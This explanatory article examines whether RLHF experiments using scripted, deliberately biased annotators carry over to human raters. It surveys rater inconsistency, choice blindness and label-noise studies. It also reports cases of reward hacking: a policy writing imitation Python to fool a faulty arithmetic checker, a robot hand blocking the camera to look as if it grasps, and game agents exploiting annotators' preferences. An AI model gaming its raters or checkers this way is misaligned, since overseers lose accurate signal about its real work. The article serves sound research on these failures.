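# Do results from scripted, biased annotators hold for human raters?

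## Scripted annotators, planted biases and the question of transfer

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on the judgments of human raters, people who evaluate the systems' output. Raters make mistakes, such as overlooking a bug in a program or taking a confident answer for a correct one. A system in training can learn to earn higher ratings through these mistakes rather than through better work, which researchers call exploitation. Experiments on exploitation often replace human raters with a simulated annotator, a program or language model that supplies the judgments. If the experimenter fixes its rule for judging in advance, mistakes included, it is a scripted annotator. Whether human raters would produce the same result is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

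### Training on human feedback

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better clip. Five hours or less of this was enough for most of their tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model, in three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward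 model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to raise the score. The model being adjusted is called the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, describes the same three steps as the basic pipeline, though developers now combine it with other kinds of training.

Human raters never see most of what the policy writes during training. The reward model's score stands in for their judgment, so it is a proxy reward.

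To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function σ of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. A difference of 3 gives 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win. Training starts with the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With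 the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and repeated choices of B would raise B's score.

The formula treats disagreement only as scatter around one underlying score. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the better clip, so no predicted preference can exceed 95%. Neither the formula nor this allowance accounts for raters who are consistently wrong in one direction. If raters reliably pick the longer answer, the fit raises the scores of long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using, on the kind of answers the annotator saw. For other kinds of answers, the score is an extrapolation.

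### Why experimenters plant errors

Suppose that training raises the score and makes answers longer but no more accurate. The raters may mistake length for quality, and the policy may have exploited this. Or the raters may have no such weakness, and the reward model, fitted to a limited set of comparisons, may have wrongly learned to favor long answers. Or the raters may like longer answers, in which case it is unclear that anything has gone wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives answer length as an example of a question with no single right label, because one user wants detail that another finds too verbose.

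More data of the same sort will not settle the question, because the answer depends partly on what ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles that a rater may have: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence about some fact, or holding authority, as a representative of the public, over what the system should do. A preference for longer answers is a mistake if the rater's job was to report which answer is accurate, but it is an instruction if the rater has authority over style.

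For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an output is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the reward used in training. Correctness is the independent standard, or ground truth. Establishing it can take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for routine training. So with real raters, nobody has a full list of errors to check the policy against.

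To plant a bias, the experimenter starts from an annotator that judges correctly, builds in one known error, and measures how far the policy comes to rely on it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They altered the checker so that it also accepted any output containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that the share of sums the policy got right fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Instead of its usual working, the policy wrote imitation Python code and printed an arbitrary number as the result. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Because the researchers still had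 the clean checker, they could follow true accuracy and the rate of false acceptance at every step, which is not possible in an experiment on human raters alone.

The same work depends on a distinction between random and systematic error. An error is random if nothing about the question or answer, other than whether the answer is correct, affects the chance of a wrong verdict. It is systematic if the chance also depends on some other property, such as a keyword, format or length. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones, because no other property of its answers makes a random error more likely.

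If a checker makes random errors, accepting a fraction a of wrong answers and rejecting a fraction b of right ones, the expected difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a and b both at 20%, the policy learns from a signal 60% as strong that still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left a model at 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without the flips, but another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. When errors are systematic, the overall error rate is a poor predictor of how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in cases where the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the policy moved towards those answers.

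Researchers who script an annotator with one systematic error have therefore chosen a kind of error that a policy can exploit. That is reasonable for studying exploitation, but it rests on the untested assumption that human raters also make systematic errors. Wen and colleagues raise a related objection to experiments that deliberately induce misleading behaviour by manipulating rewards, data or prompts, which is that their conclusions are assumed to carry over to ordinary training, where nobody intended the flaw.

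### What a script holds constant

External validity is the extent to which a finding holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. Findings from an artificial set-up can still have it. For example, a finding from a laboratory kept colder than any home can still hold in homes if temperature has no bearing on the effect. But a finding may not hold elsewhere if the experiment fixes something on which the effect depends. A scripted annotator fixes who is judging, on what occasion, and after how much experience of the system, all of which vary with human raters.

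If a scripted annotator always prefers the longer of two answers, the reward model can widen the gap between their scores as far as its training allows, and nothing else about the answers counts. Suppose instead that 100 people judge the same pair, and 70 favour long answers while 30 favour short ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85. If a factual slip lowers an answer's score by 1.5 points on the same scale, padding no longer makes up for it. If the raters split evenly, the gap is zero and the policy gains nothing from length, even though every rater is biased.

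Differences between people can thus weaken or cancel an exploit, and one result from the arithmetic experiments is consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi note that a trigger that worked only half the time gave the policy too small an advantage for it to exploit. But averaging over people does not make the score neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the score from pooled comparisons depends on how the researchers sampled and combined them. In a group recruited elsewhere, 30 percent might prefer long answers and 70 percent short ones, which would teach the policy to write short answers. Differences between raters also offer no protection if the policy can tell the raters apart, because it can then write long answers for those who like them and short ones for the rest.

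The same person also judges differently from one occasion to the next. A rater may want a full answer to a medical question and a single line about opening hours. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 95% of the time on medical questions and 45% of the time on opening hours. The average over equal numbers of both is again 70%, but the gap in score is now 2.94 for medical questions and −0.20 for opening hours. The reward model takes the question as input and can learn both values, so the policy would pad its medical answers heavily and not the others, whereas an experiment with the fixed script would lead us to expect padding everywhere.

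Other features of the labelling session are missing from the reward model's input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue, instructions and interface design among the factors that affect labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that paid annotators work in managed production systems, where working conditions might shift many raters' judgments together. If tired raters all skim, and skimming favours the answer that looks more thorough, adding more tired raters does not remove the bias. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable claim, not a measured effect. There is better evidence that human inconsistency is systematic. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the least consistent annotators, and the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

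Finally, people react to the system they are judging. A rater who has read fifty padded answers may begin to mark padding down, so that it no longer raises ratings, whereas a scripted annotator scores padding the same way however much of it has come before. A rater who has come to trust the system may instead check less.

How much this matters depends on when raters make their comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of theirs on models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so their raters had little chance to react to habits that training produced. A reward model that is fitted once and never updated also behaves much like a script. Christiano and colleagues gathered new comparisons throughout training, and they report that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A scripted annotator is therefore a closer stand-in for the raters in Ouyang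 and colleagues' setup than for those in Christiano and colleagues'.

It is also uncertain how readily raters adapt. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to correct labels that a machine had already filled in, and tested whether seeing three errors at the start changed how they worked afterwards. Those who saw the errors overcorrected slightly more, but the effect was so small that the paper calls it possibly spurious. The result is weaker evidence against slow adaptation than against quick adaptation, since people saw only three errors at the start and correcting labels differs from choosing between two answers. A rise in raters' errors during training would not show adaptation either, because raters can make more errors when the model's answers change, even if they judge as they did before. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where the same automatic checker caught 68% of wrong answers from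 a weak model and 17% from a stronger one.

### Label, error and outcome agreement

Researchers can compare a simulated annotator with human annotators in at least three ways. Label agreement is how often the two judge the same item the same way. Error agreement is how far they are wrong on the same items and for the same reasons, and measuring it requires a ground truth. Outcome agreement is whether a policy trained on simulated feedback behaves the same as one trained on human feedback.

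A script and a human rater can agree on most labels without sharing any errors. For example, both might label 100 pairs of answers, each with a known better one. The rater gets ten pairs wrong, all of them cases where the worse answer sounds more confident. The script gets ten different pairs wrong, where the worse answer is longer. They agree on the other 80 pairs, but training on the script's labels could push a policy toward longer answers, while training on the rater's labels could push it toward more confident ones.

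A human rater and a script can make the same errors for different reasons, and those reasons affect how each judges new answers. Suppose both misjudge the same ten pairs, the rater because long answers look thorough and the script because it counts words. If the policy then starts repeating its last paragraph three times, the script will still rate its answers highly, but the rater probably won't.

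Real disagreements have patterns of this kind. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle other people's emotions, rankings by two simulated users correlated with a human ranking at 0.82 and 0.70. Most of the remaining gap came from a few models. Human annotators disliked some habits that the simulators seem to have weighted less, such as stray inner monologue in the middle of a reply. Training a policy on those simulators would do little to discourage such habits.

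Training widens such gaps. Label agreement is an average over the outputs available when it was measured, and training then changes the outputs. If script and rater disagree on only 2 pairs in 100, all of which have an answer containing a certain phrase, training can lead the policy to put that phrase into every answer. The 98% agreement then no longer describes the policy's outputs. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) showed theoretically that a small error in one's model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward inferred from that person's behaviour, although under some assumptions the average error stays small. The collapses that Egashira and colleagues produced in 2026 show that a low initial error rate does not protect language models either. A standard accuracy check does not reliably reveal the problem.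 In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted enough labels to halve the reward signal, yet accuracy on pairs of answers hardly changed.

Outcome agreement can fail even when no bias has been planted in the annotator. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a single GPT-4 annotator agreed with crowdworkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but training on its labels did not reproduce the overoptimisation (training past the point where a higher score still means better outputs) that appeared with human labels. Outcome agreement can also hold without error agreement, since a script that counts words and a rater who admires thoroughness may both produce a long-winded policy. To test for outcome agreement, researchers have to train once on simulated labels and again on human ones, but they use simulated annotators in large part to avoid the cost of human labels.

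## How human raters err when they compare model answers

To judge whether a scripted annotator errs as people do, researchers need to know what mistakes people make. Ordinary preference datasets do not show this, because they usually hold one choice per pair of answers and no record of which answer was better. In several studies, researchers have instead interfered with the rating task, repeated it, or paid for a slower second judgment. Much of what they found is instability in raters' choices, which does not by itself show that the choices were wrong.

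### Choice blindness

Psychologists first found choice blindness in experiments with photographs. People picked one of two faces, the experimenter secretly gave them the other, and they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many then explained in detail a choice they had not made. Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people rate chatbot answers.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. In each of 20 trials, participants read a conversation from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, saw two possible replies side by side and selected the better one. On ten trials, a new page appeared less than a second later. It presented one reply as the participant's choice and asked them to explain why they had selected it. On four of those ten trials, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

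Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. Wu then used language models to sort the explanations by which reply they fitted, and checked the sorting by hand. In 42 cases (21%), people defended the substituted reply with details that came from it. One participant had chosen a reply that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, was then shown one that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". In 69 cases (34.5%), the explanation still fitted the original choice. In the remaining 71 (35.5%), it was too vague to match to either reply, as in "Good response. I like it".

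The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the swap came after the choice, and the choice is what a reward model ordinarily learns from. A participant could have made a careful, well-reasoned choice and still failed to notice that the text had changed, especially as the page showed no second reply for comparison. The 69 explanations that fitted the original choice suggest that some participants remembered what they had liked. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant mentioned it in the explanation. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including people who reported none of their four swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

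The experiment casts doubt on using raters' written reasons to check their labels. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices may get a fluent justification for either answer. The experiment leaves open whether the same people would make the same choices again, which Wu lists as a question for future work.

### Asking the same rater twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how assistants should use what they remember about a person, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own choices. Ten participants compared pairs of answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When they had first rated an answer only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. For the other 46 comparisons, the figure works out at 74%. The researchers then left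 the "slightly better" choices out of their tests of models. Ten people are too few to estimate how inconsistent raters are in general, but the results suggest that they are most inconsistent when the answers are close.

Raters can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Staying within one point is a looser standard than picking the same side, since a one-point change can turn a slight preference into none. This makes the two results hard to compare.

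Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two larger existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a request was, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of items with similar meaning that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a single rater's scores.

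By that definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Both PRISM figures can be right only if the most inconsistent raters contributed few pairs each, which makes their individual percentages unreliable. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought four of those pairs differed in ways that should change the score. For example, one request was about winning the trust of children under 12 online, and its match was about teenagers of 14 to 16. A rater who scored these 20 points apart because of the age difference still counted as inconsistent.

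The other three pairs each contained one request worded in two ways, so they give better evidence. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contained 44 cases in which a rater scored exactly the same reply at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater probably had no opinion to report. In 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, because the reply could reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, one person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it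 as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like slips, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the question. The researchers relied on their own reading to sort the cases. They also looked only at ratings that were already inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

Inattention does not fully explain these errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and that inconsistency varied with the wording and type of content. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

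In PluriHarms, 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm changed when the researchers removed the least consistent raters. Inconsistent raters tended to be more lenient, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistency were just scatter around a shared average, removing these raters would not push the average in one direction. But the dataset has no ground truth for harm, so we cannot tell which verdicts were right, and the lenient raters were not necessarily mistaken. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to differ by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

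### What reversed labels do to a reward model

In another experiment, Wu measured how much unreliable labels harm reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF and randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu then trained reward models on each version, starting from DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Each reward model scored 8,552 unseen pairs.

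The reward margin is the average difference in score between the answer the human rater chose and the one they rejected. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved this margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often the chosen answer gets the higher score, hardly changed. For DeBERTa it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only when 50% of labels were reversed and they no longer carried any information.

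Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, A scores 1 point higher. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 64% and the gap to 0.57. The same reversal shrinks a gap of 3 to 1.2. Every gap gets smaller, but A still scores above B, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

To test whether the smaller margins matter, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the answer that a corrupted reward model scored highest, and rescored it with the model trained on intact labels. Choosing this way raised the score by 0.335 when the labels were intact, but not at all when half were reversed. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Wu did not ask people to judge the chosen answers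 or train a policy by reinforcement learning, where the damage could be greater.

Random reversals can also bias the reward model. With half the labels reversed, its scores still correlated with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). A reward model can therefore come to favour long answers even if no rater did. Although a policy cannot exploit random errors in the annotator, it may be able to exploit what the reward model learns in place of the missing signal.

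It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, but only for the pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the clear pairs left most of the signal in place, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. Reversing the close pairs changed DeBERTa's preferred answer in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear pairs. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs.

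People seem to change their minds mostly about close pairs. In the three-day test, participants failed to repeat 41% of their "slightly better" choices and 26% of the others. Simulations that reverse labels at a uniform rate, as AlpacaFarm's simulated crowdworkers do when noise is added to their choices, therefore put too many errors on pairs that people would nearly always get right and too few on the pairs they find hard. Going by Wu's results, such a simulation would understate the harm from a given number of wrong labels.

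The size of the difference is uncertain because Wu reversed every close pair, which simulates a rater who reliably picks the worse answer when two answers are close. A rater who is merely unsure would get about half of those pairs right, so 60% of all pairs would have to be toss-ups to produce 30% wrong labels. Nobody has yet compared this more realistic kind of error with uniform reversals at the same rate. The thresholds of 16.3% and 32.6% also exclude the errors already in HH-RLHF, and Wu's 50 participants agreed with its existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

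### Errors that raters share

Adding raters helps when their mistakes are independent. A policy can get more reward from a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, and the best evidence of such a mistake concerns confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models of that time write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive tone and others for a cautious, uncertain one. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 for quality, and another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error. Neither group saw the instructions given to the models. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

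Crowdworkers underreported factual errors in texts of every tone, and more so when the texts were more assertive. The error rate they reported was 5.3 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious texts, 16.2 points below for texts written with no instruction about tone, and 22.3 points below for assertive texts. They also underreported how often texts misrepresented the material in the request, by 7.9, 10.6 and 16.9 points respectively. These figures exclude the model's refusals to answer, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

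This evidence comes closer to showing real error than a rater changing their mind does, because a factual claim is either true or false. But Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, since they had designed the experiment. The figures also compare only overall rates, so they do not show whether different crowdworkers missed the same errors.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's expected overall quality score by 0.95 points, while a factual error lowered it by only 0.35. Assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, though this alone does not prove bias, because better texts may also sound more assertive. In either case, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour assertive writing. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality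 scores. They call that evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways.

Another result suggests that people do not judge each quality separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes inserted a text that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments. Most scripted biases do not work this way. A script that adds points for confidence adds them whether or not the text is relevant, whereas a person who already dislikes a text may give it no credit for confidence.

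Giving a scripted annotator a bias towards confident answers therefore has some basis in human behaviour, but a script that accepts every confident answer would exaggerate that bias. The crowdworkers did find factual errors in assertive texts, but fewer of them. Wu's participant who praised the reply about Lucifer in 2026 suggests that the weakness persists, although a single case can't show how common it is.

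Raters' mental state is another possible source of shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people under sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose that 20% of ratings come from people in this state, and that it raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The share of all ratings that favor the comforting answer then rises by 3 points (20% of 15), for example from 50% to 53%.

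Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the share of raters choosing the comforting answer rises from 50% to 53%, its reward rises by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. Training can magnify this gap, by an amount that depends on the penalty RLHF usually includes for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the penalty has strength λ, then in the ideal case the odds of the model giving the comforting answer rather than the other grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ). When λ is 0.1, they more than triple.

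These numbers are illustrations, and the paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and it has no direct evidence of the effect among people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, but only companies with private rating records can check that. The other four concern how models behave, and a company could produce similar behaviour by deliberately making its chatbot warm. Ratings that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Until somebody runs the audit, experimenters have no measured value to use when scripting a strained rater.

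### Mistakes and differences of standard

Raters who change their choice when they compare the same two answers again have not necessarily made a mistake, because they may find the answers equally good. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for another, does not show that the original choice was a mistake either, because people can miss the swap whether or not they chose well.

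*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. For 7% of the labels, none of the eight models agreed with the human choice, and for another 19%, only one to three did. Three new annotators then judged 160 of the answer pairs and explained their reasons. Unlike the original raters, they could also say that both answers were good or both were bad.

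Among labels that no reward model supported and that most of the new annotators also rejected, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mistakes. In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, but the original rater preferred the reply that suggested board games again. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes. In 37%, annotators saw the same flaw but differed over how serious it was. In 29%, they valued different things, such as a direct answer or a follow-up question, and in 28%, the request was a matter of taste, such as where to travel.

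Some labels were more or less arbitrary picks rather than mistakes or preferences, because the original form required raters to choose an answer even when both were harmful or irrelevant. A scripted annotator that prefers one answer in every pair will not reproduce these arbitrary labels.

Comparing raters' labels with reward models' preferences is good for catching one person's mistake but poor at catching errors that many people share. Reward models learn from human ratings, so they can inherit human weaknesses. If raters and reward models both favour assertive answers, they will agree, and the label will look reliable. This matters for the study of exploitation because shared errors are the kind a policy can exploit most easily. The percentages also come from small samples of 40 pairs at each of four levels of agreement.

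Even experts differ in the standards they apply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

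The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The disagreement looks milder in points, as scores deviated by about half a point on average, with more spread for answers that might support suicidal thoughts (0.60) than for those that might punish ADHD behaviour (0.46). The correlation can also be low when the answers are similar, which leaves little real variation for raters to agree on.

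But the psychiatrists disagreed systematically about how clearly each answer set out the limits of an AI system. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues regard both positions as defensible within psychiatric practice.

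If a researcher treated the majority view as ground truth, the strict psychiatrist would seem to have made hundreds of errors. Averaging does not solve the problem either, because the two psychiatrists' mean scores on this quality were 3.8 and 2.1, and the midpoint of about 3 matches neither standard.

Training on the pooled scores would give a policy an incentive to add a line to every answer saying that it comes from an AI, because the line would satisfy the strict psychiatrist and probably lower the other's score only a little. This would resemble the behavior of the arithmetic policy that learned to write "python" because a faulty checker rewarded the word. Whether it counts as exploitation depends on whether users need the reminder, and we can't determine that from the psychiatrists' scores.

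## Scripted teachers in games and robot control

Researchers can check human labels more easily when training agents to play video games or control simulated robots than when training chatbots, because the game or simulator already keeps a score that can serve as ground truth. A program that reads the score, which the robotics literature calls a scripted teacher, can stand in for the human rater. Researchers can then run the same training on human and scripted labels and compare the resulting agents, which directly tests outcome agreement.

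### The same training on human and scripted labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. In some runs, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared clips. In others, a synthetic annotator always preferred the clip with the higher score and called a tie if the scores were equal.

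On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels were usually about as effective as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only matched 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. The contractors may have made mistakes, disagreed with each other within a run, or worked at an uneven pace, so that too many labels covered the same narrow range of situations. Uneven pace is unrelated to the contractors' judgment, but a program that answers instantly avoids it. The worst result was in Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

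In two cases, agents scored higher when trained on people's choices than on the program's, because people departed from the score. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". The simulator's score also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and helped less. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so it seldom learns anything from the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, which gave the agent something to learn from.

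These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the robotics tasks. The researchers had also removed a penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the scores the synthetic annotator used, because people can't see torques in a video. With the penalty left in, the human and synthetic annotators would presumably have disagreed more.

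In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games and also gave the agents recordings of an expert player. They examined more closely why human labels did worse. Human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most of the other games.

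Human labels can give worse results than synthetic ones because raters make mistakes or because they want something other than a high score. To separate these two causes, Ibarz and colleagues trained on synthetic labels with some reversed at random. Their human annotators had mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. Random reversals at that rate seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most games, so mistakes explain only part of why human labels did worse.

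The rest came from what the annotators were trying to teach. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about the agent hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless movements that the reward model scored highly.

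A synthetic annotator with randomly reversed labels would not reproduce the dropped balls, since random reversals do not favour hitting over scoring. An experimenter could add a bias towards hitting the ball, but would have to know about it first. The comparison is also a little less clear because people labelled new clips about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds of training, while the synthetic annotator did so after every round.

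### An error that nobody planted

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the project with Christiano, describes the best-known case from this period of a system exploiting human error. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

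Anyone watching that video would tend to make the same mistake, so more evaluators would not have helped much. A scripted teacher that reads the object's position from a simulator cannot make it. To script the mistake, an experimenter would have to suspect the camera beforehand and build a teacher that judges from the camera image. Early label agreement would probably not have raised suspicion either, because a randomly moving hand rarely lines up with both the camera and the object.

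The post has no figures on how many evaluators the robot fooled or for how long, and no information on whether they would eventually have noticed. It is good evidence that human errors can be exploited even when nobody introduced them deliberately, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The robot hand case also shows that continued labelling protects against reward exploitation only when annotators can see that the behaviour is bad. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models that were no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. With labelling throughout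 training, the researchers saw no lasting exploitation of this kind, because annotators could mark the bad behaviour down as soon as it became common. With the robot hand, the labels themselves were wrong, and more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick.

### The B-Pref teachers

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, considered a perfect scripted teacher unrealistic and wrote several imperfect ones. Their starting point is an extended Bradley-Terry formula:

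P(clip i preferred to clip j) = σ(β(G_i − G_j)), where G_i = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t, summed over steps t = 1 to H of clip i

Here r_t is the true reward at step t, H is the number of steps in the clip and σ is again the logistic function. The rationality constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with the higher G. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that it picks the clip with the higher G approaches 1. The discount factor γ sets how much earlier steps count. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. Below 1, the last step still has a weight of 1, but the weight shrinks the further back a step is.

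Three further settings let a teacher reverse its answer with probability ε, decline to answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold, and call a tie if the totals are close enough. Each imperfect teacher in the benchmark differs from the ideal one in a single setting.

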